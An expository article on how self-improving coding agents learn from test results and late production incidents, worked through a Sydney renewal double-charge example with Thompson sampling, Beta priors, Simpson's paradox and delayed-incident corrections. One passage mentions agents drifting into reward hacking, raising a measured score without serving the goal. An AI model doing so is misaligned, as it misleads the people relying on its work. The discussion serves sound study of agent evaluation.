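# How self-improving coding agents should learn from test results and production incidents

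## How a coding agent learns from its own runs

A coding agent is a large language model that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes. A program called the harness supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Many coding agents begin every task from the same state. An agent may use a failed test to write a better patch, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. A self-improving coding agent changes itself based on its own runs and keeps those changes for later work. It might keep a note on how to run a project's tests, a new rule in its harness, or new values for the model's parameters.

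What the agent keeps depends on which results it learns from, and some arrive much later than others. Automated tests produce results in minutes, but a failure in production can take weeks to appear, and someone then has to work out which change caused it.

### One bug fix, from task to incident

Suppose a company sells subscriptions, and a program renews them overnight, London time. Customers in Sydney complain that their renewals go through in the middle of the working day. An engineer gives the problem to a coding agent, which can choose from more than one strategy, or reusable way of doing a task. It could write a test that fails because of the bug and then edit the code until the test passes, or it could find similar code elsewhere in the repository and adapt it. The agent chooses to write the test first. Its patch (the edit to the code) moves the Sydney renewals to 2:30 a.m. Sydney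 time.

The patch then has to pass the gates, which are the automatic and human checks a change must pass before it ships. The code builds, the old tests and the new one pass, a security scan finds nothing, and a colleague reads and approves the change. She merges it into the shared code, and the company releases it the next day. Renewals run on time for five weeks. Then the clocks in Sydney go back from 3 a.m. to 2 a.m., so 2:30 a.m. occurs twice, and the program charges customers renewing that night twice.

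The production outcome of a shipped change is what it does in real use, good or bad. Here it includes both the five quiet weeks and the double charge. An incident is a failure in production serious enough for people to record and trace it. To trace this double charge, someone has to notice that only Sydney customers paid twice, find the change to the schedule, and find the run in which the agent wrote it. Until someone does that, the agent cannot connect the incident to any choice it made.

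| Time since the task began | Event | Signal for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Build | The code compiles, or an error message gives the line |
| 5 minutes | Tests | A pass or a fail for each test |
| 20 minutes | Security scan | A list of findings, here empty |
| 10 hours | Review and merge | Approval, comments or rejection |
| 1 day to 5 weeks | Release and ordinary use | No complaints, which is weak evidence that the patch is sound |
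| 5 weeks | Incident | Double charges, cause unknown |
| 5 weeks and some days | Tracing | A link from the double charges to the patch, and so to the strategy |

These times are invented, but measurements from real projects are similar. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on bugs from open-source projects. On one bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the median session took 88 seconds, including tests. Review can add hours to this. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that await a decision) by coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. The median wait was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. In the public repositories behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026),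 the share of agents' pull requests that got no review started above 50% and fell to about 12% by February 2026, near the rate of about 14% for humans' pull requests.

There is less evidence to learn from after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by agents for 30 days each and confirmed a later fix for 4.5% of them. About half of the fixes came within the first week. The double charge in Sydney happened five weeks after the merge, so it would have fallen outside the study's window.

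Faults can stay hidden far longer than that. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) reports a pilot study of 20 Linux kernel bugs found by a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. On average, the fuzzer found a bug about 405 days after it was introduced. For about 331 of those days it could not have found the bug, for instance because another bug blocked the way. *Latent Mutants* (2025) cites earlier work in which real faults lay dormant for between 90 days and 11 years. *SoK* (2026), a study of how developers find and fix kernel bugs, reports a median wait of about three weeks from crash to patch. On average, half of a bug's total delay passes before anyone posts a first patch. A company that is overcharging its customers will presumably move faster, but it still has to find the cause.

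### Changing the program and changing the agent

The Sydney patch changed the renewal program but not the agent. For the agent to change, something from the run has to stay in its harness or its model and affect a later task. In a small example from Treude and Baltes, each session ended with a command asking the agent to review its work and propose changes to its harness. In one SymPy session, the agent had tried to run the tests with pytest, a common test program that its environment lacked, before it found the project's own test runner. In its review, it proposed a short instruction file that named the right runner. Treude and Baltes then gave another SymPy bug to fresh sessions. The agent tried pytest first in all five sessions without the file and in none of the sessions with it.

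The same file also told the agent to run the project's style checks before finishing, and the median session grew from 88 seconds to 156. Some lessons transferred badly. One file, for the documentation tool Sphinx, listed two tests that already failed and told the agent to assume its own edits had caused any other failure. On an unrelated bug, four of the five sessions with this file reran tests on the unmodified code to see which failures were old, which the file should have made unnecessary. None of the sessions without the file did this. In the seven evaluations where sessions ran into the problem a change was meant to fix, two changes removed the unwanted action, one reduced it and four made no difference. The number of bugs solved hardly changed. With five sessions on each side, these results are closer to case studies than to statistics, but they show that a lesson can be true of the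 task it came from and still not help with the next one.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, an August survey of 108 methods, put the difference between program and agent into notation. They write the agent at adaptation round $t$ as

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ stands for its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), $H_t$ for its architecture (the harness, the order of work and any division of labour among several agents) and $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters. Running the agent on a task $q$ in an environment $E$ gives three things:

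$$(z_t, \tau_t, f_t) = \text{Execute}(A_t, q, E)$$

Here $z_t$ is the software that comes out, such as the Sydney patch, $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did and observed, and $f_t$ is the feedback. An update rule $U$ turns the record and the feedback into a new version of the agent:

$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

The tilde marks a proposal. If the proposal passes an acceptance step, it becomes $A_{t+1}$ and is used for later work; otherwise, $A_{t+1}$ is the same as $A_t$. In the SymPy case, the instruction file was a proposal until the researchers had it installed.

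Zhou and colleagues also distinguish between when an agent observes a result, proposes an update, adopts it and reuses it. These moments can be far apart, and a late incident may occur after the agent has already adopted and reused an update. On the day of the merge, $f_t$ contains only positive results. The agent can propose "write the failing test first" as a standing preference, adopt it that evening and reuse it the next morning. If it closes ten tasks a day, it makes about 350 more choices before the clocks go back and the incident occurs.

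Keeping a change is not yet improvement. Zhou and colleagues require that the new agent do better than the old one on later tasks under comparable conditions, and they write the expected gain as

$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\left[s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\right]$$

which is the average difference in score $s$ over tasks $q$ from a distribution $D$, with the same budget $B$ for both versions. A great deal hangs on $s$. If it counts passed tests, the Sydney patch gets full marks, and a habit that tends to produce such patches looks like progress.

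### Where the agent keeps a lesson

The survey sorts methods by which part of $A_t$ they mainly change. Of the 108 methods, 51 mainly change assets, the most of any part. For example, SWE-Exp, a system for fixing bugs, condenses successful and failed repairs into a bank of experience that the agent consults on later bugs. Another 43 methods mainly change the architecture. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model rewrites the agent's source code, and the system scores each variant on coding tasks and archives the variants as starting points for further rewriting.

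The remaining 14 change the model's parameters. Agent-RLVR lets an agent attempt a task, offers guidance if the unit tests fail, and lets it try again. Training then shifts the model towards the attempts that passed. After a single training cycle, the model solved 22.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, up from 9.4%.

A preference for writing the failing test first could be stored as a line in memory, a rule in the harness that blocks edits until a failing test exists, or a tendency in the model's parameters. Where it is stored matters once an incident shows that the preference needs correcting. An engineer can delete a line of memory or revert a rule, but going back to earlier parameters also discards everything else the model learned in that round of training. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found no commercial coding agent that publicly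 documents lasting parameter updates from its users' repositories, although many keep memories and skills.

### What existing methods learn from

For each method, Zhou and colleagues recorded the evidence it uses to build or select updates. One method can use several kinds.

| Kind of signal | Examples | Methods out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution outcomes | Test results, builds | 99 |
| Coding trajectories | Searches, edits, retries | 87 |
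| Diagnostic evidence | Compiler messages, error logs | 55 |
| Model judgments | Critiques or rankings by a language model | 43 |
| Repository context | Issues, past commits, dependencies | 37 |
| Quality attributes | Speed, memory use, security | 21 |
| Human judgments | Code review, developers' corrections | 5 |

The table has no row for production incidents. An incident could still be counted under another heading, as a bug report in the repository or an error log among the diagnostics, so the counts do not prove that no method has ever learned from one. They do suggest that the practice is too rare for the survey to have given it a category. The bottom row shows that only 5 methods learn from human judgments of any kind, even though human review is also a gate. Agents learn overwhelmingly from the automatic gates. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on reward signals for coding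 agents, describes the use of user feedback as still largely passive and offline, with developers extracting it from old interaction logs for a later round of training.

Every change gets a test result, whereas only 4–5% of merged changes get a confirmed fix within a month, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. A failed test also identifies the broken condition, and a compiler error often gives the line. Tests are repeatable too, because an engineer can save the repository version, the environment and the command, then run the old and new agents on the same task. Unreliable tests and changing dependencies sometimes prevent an exact repeat, but nobody can rerun that night in Sydney on real customers with a different patch. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, accordingly recommends test execution as the main reward for bug fixing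 wherever a repository has tests.

Gates are less of a burden than waiting for incidents, but they still require many runs. Scoring 20 candidate agents on 60 tasks takes 1,200 runs, and each new round of candidates adds more. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "evaluate-and-select" and describes an agent that avoids it. The agent writes several modifications of its own code, compares them by reading them, and combines those that fit together. It adopts the result if the program still runs and keeps its required interfaces. On 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, its success rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent can therefore choose among changes to itself without scoring every candidate on tasks. This one still needed some checks, because its performance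 collapsed without the filter for invalid programs.

Gates provide no evidence about conditions that nobody wrote a check for. *AgentX* (2026), which describes an agent that modifies an industrial recommender system, gives examples from close to production. A patch can compile but lack a required registration in the processing pipeline, or it can implement the right idea but be active by default because it lacks the safeguard that should keep it off. Engineers who know about these failures can add gates for them, but nobody had thought of the repeated hour in Sydney.

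Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, works well for gate results, which arrive quickly. It is less clear how a production incident should change the agent's preference among strategies, because incidents are rare and expensive, their causes may be in doubt, and they can arrive weeks late, after hundreds of further choices. But an agent that learns from gate results alone may keep relying on a strategy that fails its users, or it may drift into reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the intended goal.

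## Choosing between strategies by Bayesian updating on gate results

The agent that fixed the Sydney renewals wrote a failing test before it edited the code. It could instead have made the smallest edit that seemed to fix the bug and relied on the tests already in the repository. Let strategy A be the minimal patch and strategy B be the test-first approach. Suppose the agent has used each on 50 bugs, and 46 of the changes made with A passed every gate on the first attempt, compared with 42 for B. B adds a test of its own to each change, so each change has one more thing that can fail a gate. Which strategy should the agent use on the next bug?

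A has the better record, 92% against 84%, but a gap of four passes in 50 runs could easily be luck. If the agent gives up B now, it will never find out whether the gap was real. The agent needs to track how uncertain it is about each strategy and take that uncertainty into account when choosing.

### From passes and failures to a posterior

In the simplest model, each run of strategy $k$ is like an independent toss of a weighted coin, with a fixed but unknown probability $p_k$ of passing the gates. The model uses only gate results, so a production incident five weeks after a run does not change the estimate of $p_k$.

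Before any runs, a prior distribution describes which values of $p_k$ are plausible. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at $p$ is

$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the formula omits a constant, which makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the curve's shape. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the curve gets narrower as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts every option at Beta(1,1), which is flat, so all pass probabilities are equally plausible at first.

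Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of what the agent then observed. If the strategy passes $s$ times and fails $f$ times, that probability is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$, and the product is

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1} \times p^{s}(1-p)^{f} = p^{\alpha+s-1}(1-p)^{\beta+f-1}$$

This is the posterior, the agent's belief after the evidence, and it is another Beta curve, with $\alpha+s$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta+f$ in place of $\beta$. To learn from a run, the agent only has to add one to the strategy's $\alpha$ for a pass or one to its $\beta$ for a failure, leaving the other strategies' numbers unchanged.

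| Strategy | Passes | Failures | Posterior from Beta(1,1) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, minimal patch | 46 | 4 | Beta(47,5) | 0.904 | 0.040 |
| B, failing test first | 42 | 8 | Beta(43,9) | 0.827 | 0.052 |

The means are a little below the raw rates of 0.92 and 0.84 because the Beta(1,1) prior in effect adds one pass and one failure to each record. This shifts the estimate most when the record is short. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the same formula to score how well a language model handles a training prompt, points out that the raw rate is zero whenever every attempt in a group fails, however large the group. The posterior mean, however, falls from 1/7 (0.14) after five failed runs to 1/52 (0.02) after 50.

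### Drawing instead of ranking

An agent that always took the highest mean would now choose A every time. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, adds a little randomness to the choice. Before each task, the agent draws one value at random from each strategy's posterior and uses the strategy with the highest draw. If it draws 0.88 for A and 0.91 for B, it uses B, then updates B's counts with the result. Each draw is a plausible pass rate for its strategy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from a guess at whether the next run will pass.

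How often does B win? For each value $x$ that B might draw, take the height of B's curve at $x$, multiply it by the chance that A's draw falls below $x$, and add up over all $x$:

$$P(\tilde{p}_B > \tilde{p}_A) = \int_0^1 f_B(x)\,F_A(x)\,dx$$

Here $\tilde{p}_A$ and $\tilde{p}_B$ are the two draws, $f_B$ is B's curve and $F_A(x)$ is the chance that A's draw is below $x$. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) gives an exact expression for the probability that B's draw exceeds A's. For Beta(47,5) and Beta(43,9) it is 0.117, so the agent still uses B for roughly one task in eight.

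Since the draws come from the posteriors, 0.117 is also the probability that B's true pass rate is higher, given the evidence and the flat priors. The agent therefore tries B about as often as B is likely to be better. If the posterior means are right, sometimes choosing B loses about one pass in every 110 runs overall. This loss shrinks as evidence accumulates. With 200 runs of each strategy at the same pass rates, B would have the higher draw less than 1% of the time.

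Continuing to try a strategy that is probably worse can prevent a permanent mistake. Russo and colleagues describe an agent with three options whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It happens to try the worst option first and succeeds twice. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate then stays with the worst one, because that estimate settles near 0.7 while the other two remain at their starting value of 0.5. In 10,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, an agent using Thompson sampling was almost always choosing the best option by the end, whereas the agent that always picked the highest estimate often was not.

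Choosing at random now and then would also avoid this trap, but the random choices would include hopeless options as often as promising ones. In another example from the tutorial, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. The second and third have the same observed success rate, but Thompson sampling chooses the third about 18% of the time and the second practically never because, of the two, only the third could still turn out to be the best.

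Some language-model agents already use this method. *IdleSpec* (2026) lets an agent use it to choose between two ways of planning ahead while it waits for a tool, though it counts the agent's own forecasts instead of gate results. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) uses it to pick which branch of a program to extend. When there is nothing to explore, random draws only add noise, so *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* uses the posterior mean as a fixed score. A team reporting how A and B are doing should likewise quote the means.

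### Where the prior comes from

A Beta(1,1) prior gives a pass rate of 5% the same weight as one of 95%, but anyone who has run coding agents on a repository knows that some pass rates are more likely than others. Russo and colleagues suggest building the prior from similar past cases. In their example of choosing among advertisements, they fit a Beta distribution for each new advertisement to the click rates of similar past ones.

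For a coding agent, the similar cases could be other repositories in the same language with a similar test suite. Suppose a new strategy C passed 80% of the time on average across such repositories, and the rates had a standard deviation of 0.10. A Beta distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$ satisfies

$$\alpha+\beta = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

which is 0.16/0.01 − 1 = 15 here, so the prior is Beta(12,3). What the agent knows from elsewhere counts as much as 15 runs in this repository. (Each repository needs a fair number of runs behind it, or the spread will mostly be noise.) The choice of prior affects what the agent tries. Against A's present posterior, a strategy that starts from Beta(12,3) wins about 16% of the draws, while one that starts from Beta(1,1) wins about 10%. A flat prior is therefore not neutral. It makes the agent slower to try a strategy that has done well elsewhere.

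The prior can also come from older runs in the same repository or from other kinds of task. Suppose the agent moves from bug fixes to dependency upgrades, and strategy B passes one of its first three runs. With a Beta(1,1) prior, B's mean would be 0.40, which is a low estimate to base on only three runs. The agent could instead start from B's 84% pass rate on bug fixes and weight it as ten runs, which gives Beta(8.4,1.6). After one pass and two failures, the mean is then 9.4/13, or 0.72. The counting rule doesn't determine the weight of ten, which is a judgement about how well results on bug fixes predict results on upgrades.

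Setting $\alpha+\beta$ too high slows learning, because the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean, weighted by $\alpha+\beta$, and the observed pass rate, weighted by the number of runs. The table shows the results for strategy A under four priors with a mean of 0.5. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) used the middle two priors for Thompson sampling among seven reference models to train a small language model.

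| Prior for A | Runs it counts for | Mean after 46 passes in 50 | Mean after 460 passes in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 2 | 0.904 | 0.918 |
| Beta(5,5) | 10 | 0.850 | 0.912 |
| Beta(10,10) | 20 | 0.800 | 0.904 |
| Beta(50,50) | 100 | 0.640 | 0.850 |

If both A and B start from Beta(50,50), their means after 50 runs each are 0.640 and 0.613, and B has the higher draw almost a third of the time instead of an eighth. Enough data will overwhelm any of these priors, but an agent that closes ten tasks a day needs 50 working days to complete 500 runs. A prior's strength should roughly match the relevance of the earlier evidence. When that relevance is hard to judge, it is safer to err toward a weak prior, since 50 runs are enough to correct it.

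### When one strategy gets the easier tasks

The coin-toss model assumes that A and B faced the same kind of task. Often they will not have. If the language model itself picked the strategy, it may have made a quick edit when the bug looked simple and written a test first when it did not. The totals in the example are compatible with the following split:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
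| Easy bugs | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Hard bugs | 7 of 10 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All bugs | 46 of 50 (92%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |

B does better than A on both easy and hard bugs but worse overall, because 40 of its 50 bugs were hard. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If each strategy had faced equal numbers of easy and hard bugs at these rates, A would have passed 84% of the time and B 90%. More runs with the same mix of bugs will only make the agent more certain of the wrong conclusion that A is better.

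Real records of coding agents contain such reversals. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares merge rates for 33,596 pull requests by five agents, with and without a credited co-author, usually a human. Overall, 53.8% of the pull requests that credited a co-author were merged, against 79.8% of the rest. But the merge rate with a credited co-author was 41 percentage points higher among Copilot's pull requests and 34 points higher among Devin's. The overall result was reversed because Codex wrote 65% of all the pull requests, had most of them merged, and almost never credited a co-author.

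The advantage within agents also shrank when the researchers compared pull requests by the same agent in the same repository. Devin's fell from 34 points to under 2. Copilot's fell to about 5, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once they excluded single-commit pull requests, many of which were unfinished drafts. Only 38 of Copilot's remaining pull requests lacked a co-author, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Each correction changed the estimate, so further corrections might change it again.

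A program that learns from pooled records can get the sign of an association wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, trained a model to predict merges from 71,677 pull requests by six agents. The model gave co-authorship a weight of −1.09 when it had only local features, such as the size of the change. The weight became +1.44 when they added the agent, repository and workflow as inputs. Neither number measures the effect of having a co-author, and their further analysis found no stable association in either direction.

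The kind of task matters as much as the agent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers accepted 84% of routine chores but only 55% of performance improvements in a set of 7,156 reviewed pull requests. Codex had a higher acceptance rate than Devin overall, 77.9% to 61.6%, but a lower one on test-writing tasks, 59.6% to 64.7%. The test-writing gap is small, and it was not among the six comparisons out of 64 that passed a strict significance test. All three studies draw on the same public collection of pull requests, AIDev, so they are not independent confirmations. They also compare agents and workflows rather than strategies within one agent, but the same Bayesian arithmetic applies to both kinds of comparison.

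One remedy is to condition on the task, in the simplest case by keeping separate counts for each strategy on each kind of task. With the split above and flat priors, the posterior means on hard bugs are 0.667 for A and 0.786 for B. The agent now chooses B in 79% of draws on hard bugs, compared with 12% under the pooled counts. On easy bugs it still leans towards A, 0.952 to 0.917, because B's record of ten passes out of ten is short. But it chooses B in 38% of those draws, so it will soon have more evidence about how well B does on easy bugs.

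Splitting the counts by task type and repository leaves less evidence for each estimate. Two strategies, nine task types and five repositories make 90 pairs of counts, most of them nearly empty. A prior pooled across task types helps, because the estimate for a combination with only three runs can draw on results from the others. The agent could also use a logistic model, which gives each strategy and task feature a weight and turns the sum into a pass probability. This needs far fewer numbers, but the agent can no longer update by adding one to a count and has to approximate the posterior. Russo and colleagues describe several ways to do so.

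Conditioning corrects only for recorded features. If A tends to get the bugs with clear reports and nobody measures clarity, the comparison stays biased. Random assignment avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on clarity or any other feature of the bug. Yu, Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that only a randomised experiment could settle whether co-authorship helps.

Thompson sampling chooses partly at random, so if the agent followed its draws without looking at the task, A and B would get similar tasks in any given week. But the odds change as evidence comes in, and if A's share grows just as the tasks get harder, A ends up with more of the hard ones. To avoid this, the agent can choose the strategy by a fair coin toss on one task in ten and compare A and B on those tasks alone. Half of them go to B, so if A really is better by 0.077, the agent loses only about 0.4 of a pass in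 every 100 tasks. But at ten tasks a day, another 50 runs of each strategy take 100 working days, and by then the agent may be running on a different model.

### When the evidence goes out of date

The coin-toss model also assumes that $p_k$ never changes. New versions of the agent's language model, new dependencies and a reorganised test suite can all change it. Pinna and colleagues saw Devin's acceptance rate climb from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, with a lot of variation from week to week, while the other agents stayed roughly level. The mix of tasks also changed. New features, which reviewers accept less readily than documentation, rose by almost 10 percentage points as a share of Devin's tasks between the early and late periods.

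Yu and colleagues measured how much such changes can hurt a prediction in the larger pull-request data set. They predicted whether a pull request would be merged using the agent, the type of task and the repository's past activity, all known when the pull request opens. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen unmerged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was 0.741 when training and test data came from the same period, and 0.710 on repositories absent from the training data. It was 0.641 when they trained the model on pull requests from before 15 August 2025 and tested it on later ones. Testing on later pull requests lowered AUC more than testing on unfamiliar repositories, although the mix of agents may also have changed over time.

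The usual answer is to let old evidence fade. In Raj and Kalyani's version of Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a count of passes $S_k$ and failures $F_k$ for each strategy and shrinks all of them after every run. For the strategy it has just used, with $r=1$ for a pass and $r=0$ for a failure,

$$S_k \leftarrow \gamma S_k + r, \qquad F_k \leftarrow \gamma F_k + (1-r)$$

For every other strategy, it multiplies both counts by $\gamma$ and adds nothing. It then draws from Beta($S_k+\alpha_0$, $F_k+\beta_0$), where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the prior, which does not fade. With $\gamma=0.98$, the latest run has weight 1, the one before it 0.98, and the one before that about 0.96. The weights add up to

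$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 50$$

So however long its history, the agent has the equivalent of 50 runs of evidence, shared among all its strategies. A run loses half its weight after 34 more runs, which takes less than four working days at ten tasks a day.

Suppose A has passed 92% of 500 runs, then a new model arrives and A passes only 60% of the next 50. With plain counts, A's estimated pass rate is still 89%, so the agent's choices barely change. With the discount, the estimate falls to 72%.

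When the agent stops using a strategy, discounting shrinks its passes and failures in proportion, so its mean hardly moves but its curve widens. If the agent uses only A for 50 runs and A keeps passing 92% of the time, A's discounted counts stay where they were, while B's 42 passes and 8 failures shrink to 15.3 and 2.9. B's mean slips from 0.827 to 0.806, its standard deviation grows from 0.052 to 0.086, and its share of the draws rises from 12% to 15%. The agent thus becomes more likely to try a strategy the longer it has gone unused, which is sensible if the strategy may have improved in the meantime.

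Russo and colleagues describe the same idea with $\gamma$ as the share forgotten, so their equivalent setting is 0.02. They also describe a simpler variant that uses only the most recent runs. Both methods suit gradual change. For sudden change, *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines Thompson sampling with a statistical test for when the odds shifted. A team that upgrades its model knows the date of the change, so it doesn't need this test. It can cut the counts that day, for example from 46 and 4 to 4.6 and 0.4, so that the old record becomes a weak prior worth five runs.

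Forgetting also throws away evidence that is still good. With a memory of 50 runs, the agent can never become much surer about A and B than it is now, and it will keep using the weaker one for at least one task in eight. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for choosing among ten language models to play five strategic games. The discounted and recent-runs versions of Thompson sampling did no better than the plain one, even against opponents that adapted. Each method was run only once per setting, for 300 rounds, and results from games may not carry over to bug fixes. Still, a team should have some sign that pass rates in its repository really drift before it sets a discount as steep as 0.98. If pass rates change only when the model does, reducing the counts at each upgrade keeps more of the evidence.

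## Adding late incidents and the cost of harm

Strategy A (the minimal patch) passes the gates more often than strategy B (the failing test first), by 92% to 84%. Suppose the team waits until every change has been in production for 90 days. By then, three of the 46 changes that A shipped have caused incidents, compared with one of B's 42, which caused the double charge in Sydney. Whether the agent should still prefer A depends on how much harm an incident does compared with the benefit of a good change.

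### The value of a strategy in two stages

Let $p$ be the chance that a change passes the gates, and let $q$ be the chance that a change that has passed causes an incident within 90 days of release. A good change is worth 1, a change that fails the gates is worth 0 because nothing ships, and an incident is worth $-L$. The expected value of using a strategy once is then

$$V = p\left[(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-L)\right] = p\left(1 - q(1+L)\right)$$

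The penalty appears as $1+L$ because an incident costs $L$ and also forfeits the 1 that a good change would have earned.

The agent can learn $q$ with the same Beta model that it uses for $p$, counting incidents and clean changes in place of passes and failures. A Beta(1,19) prior is a better start than a flat one, which would put the incident rate at 50% before any evidence. The Beta(1,19) prior has a mean of 5%, close to the 4.5% of merged changes for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed a later fix, and it has the same weight as 20 shipped changes. A's posterior is then Beta(4,62), with a mean of 0.061, and B's is Beta(2,60), with a mean of 0.032.

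| Cost of an incident, $L$ | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 20 | −0.25 | 0.27 |

A leads until $L$ reaches about 1.7. Few incidents have an $L$ that low, since tracing and repairing a fault usually takes longer than the original fix. Once $L$ exceeds 15.5, A's value is negative, so the team would do better to ship nothing than to use A. B's value stays positive until $L$ reaches 30.

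To use these values in Thompson sampling, the agent draws a $p$ and a $q$ for each strategy, computes $V$ from each pair and chooses the strategy with the higher $V$. At $L=10$, it chooses B about three-quarters of the time. It still chooses A otherwise because there have been only four incidents, and the posteriors leave a 20% chance that A's true incident rate is lower.

### When no incident has happened yet

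The changes counted above have all had 90 days in production. On most days, the agent has to make decisions with newer changes in its record, and a change that has caused no incident after a week may still contain an undiscovered fault. If the agent counts every change without an incident as a success, it will overrate whatever it has used recently.

Suppose A shipped its 46 changes recently, and the team knows from past incidents how quickly faults tend to appear. The numbers below are invented.

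| Age of the change | Changes shipped | Share of 90-day incidents that surface by this age | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Two weeks | 16 | 30% | 4.8 |
| Five weeks | 15 | 60% | 9.0 |
| All | 46 | 33% | 15.3 |

One incident has surfaced so far. If the agent treats the other 45 changes as clean, its estimate of $q$ is $(1+1)/(20+46)$, or 3.0%. But only about a third of the incidents that these changes will cause should have appeared by now, so 46 young changes carry about as much evidence as 15 old ones. Let $F(a)$ be the share of incidents that surface by age $a$, $I$ the number of incidents so far and $a_i$ the age of change $i$. The corrected estimate is

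$$\hat{q} = \frac{1+I}{20+\sum_i F(a_i)} = \frac{2}{35.3} \approx 5.7\%$$

This is close to the 6.1% that the agent will calculate once the changes are 90 days old. The uncorrected figure makes A look twice as safe as it will look later. Without the correction, an agent that compared a strategy adopted last month with one adopted last spring would favour the newer one just because it is newer.

Advertisers ran into this problem earlier. A person may click on an advertisement within seconds and buy the product days later or never. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite figures from the advertising company Criteo, where only 35% of purchases came within the first hour and about 13% came from advertisements shown more than two weeks before. Their estimator divides the purchases seen so far by the number of times the program showed the advertisement,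 with each showing weighted by the chance that a resulting purchase would have come by now. The formula for $\hat{q}$ does the same and adds a prior. They also explain why the agent cannot just record each result as it arrives. No result arrives when a person will never buy, so the record would contain only purchases and put the purchase rate at 100%.

Vernade and colleagues assume that the delay distribution is known and is the same for every option. Either assumption may not hold for a coding agent. If minimal patches tend to break only in rare conditions, A's incidents will surface later than B's, and a common $F$ will make A look safer than it is. The team also has to estimate $F$ from incidents it has already traced, and four months of records include only faults that surfaced within four months. The 90-day limit in the definition of $q$ avoids part of this difficulty and makes $q$ measurable,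 but it gives zero weight to faults that surface later, such as a date bug that appears only in the next leap year.

A longer limit would catch more faults but make the agent wait longer for complete records. Vernade and colleagues prove that in the long run no method learns faster than one that ignores all results still inside the waiting period. But in their simulations, weighting by age learned much faster when the whole run lasted only about as long as the waiting period. Coding agents are closer to these short runs, since a team may well change the underlying model before it has collected a second set of 90-day results.

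Delay also affects how the agent should choose while it waits. Work on this uses the multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, and measures performance by regret, the total payoff lost compared with using the best option every time. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, left Thompson sampling unchanged and updated each posterior whenever a result came in. With two options whose success rates differ by $\Delta$, they show that regret over $T$ choices grows no faster than

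$$\frac{\log T}{\Delta}\left(\frac{1}{s_1}+\frac{1}{s_2}\right) + \left(d_1(s_1)+d_2(s_2)\right)\Delta$$

where $d_k(s)$ is the delay within which a share $s$ of option $k$'s results arrive. The bound holds for any shares, so with $s_1=s_2=\tfrac{1}{2}$ it depends only on the median delays, and a few results that never arrive do little damage. The second term has no $T$ in it. Delay therefore adds a roughly fixed loss at the start and does not make every later choice worse. In simulations with several kinds of delay, Thompson sampling matched or beat methods designed for delayed results. Its random draws help, because an agent that always picks the current favourite repeats one choice until news arrives.

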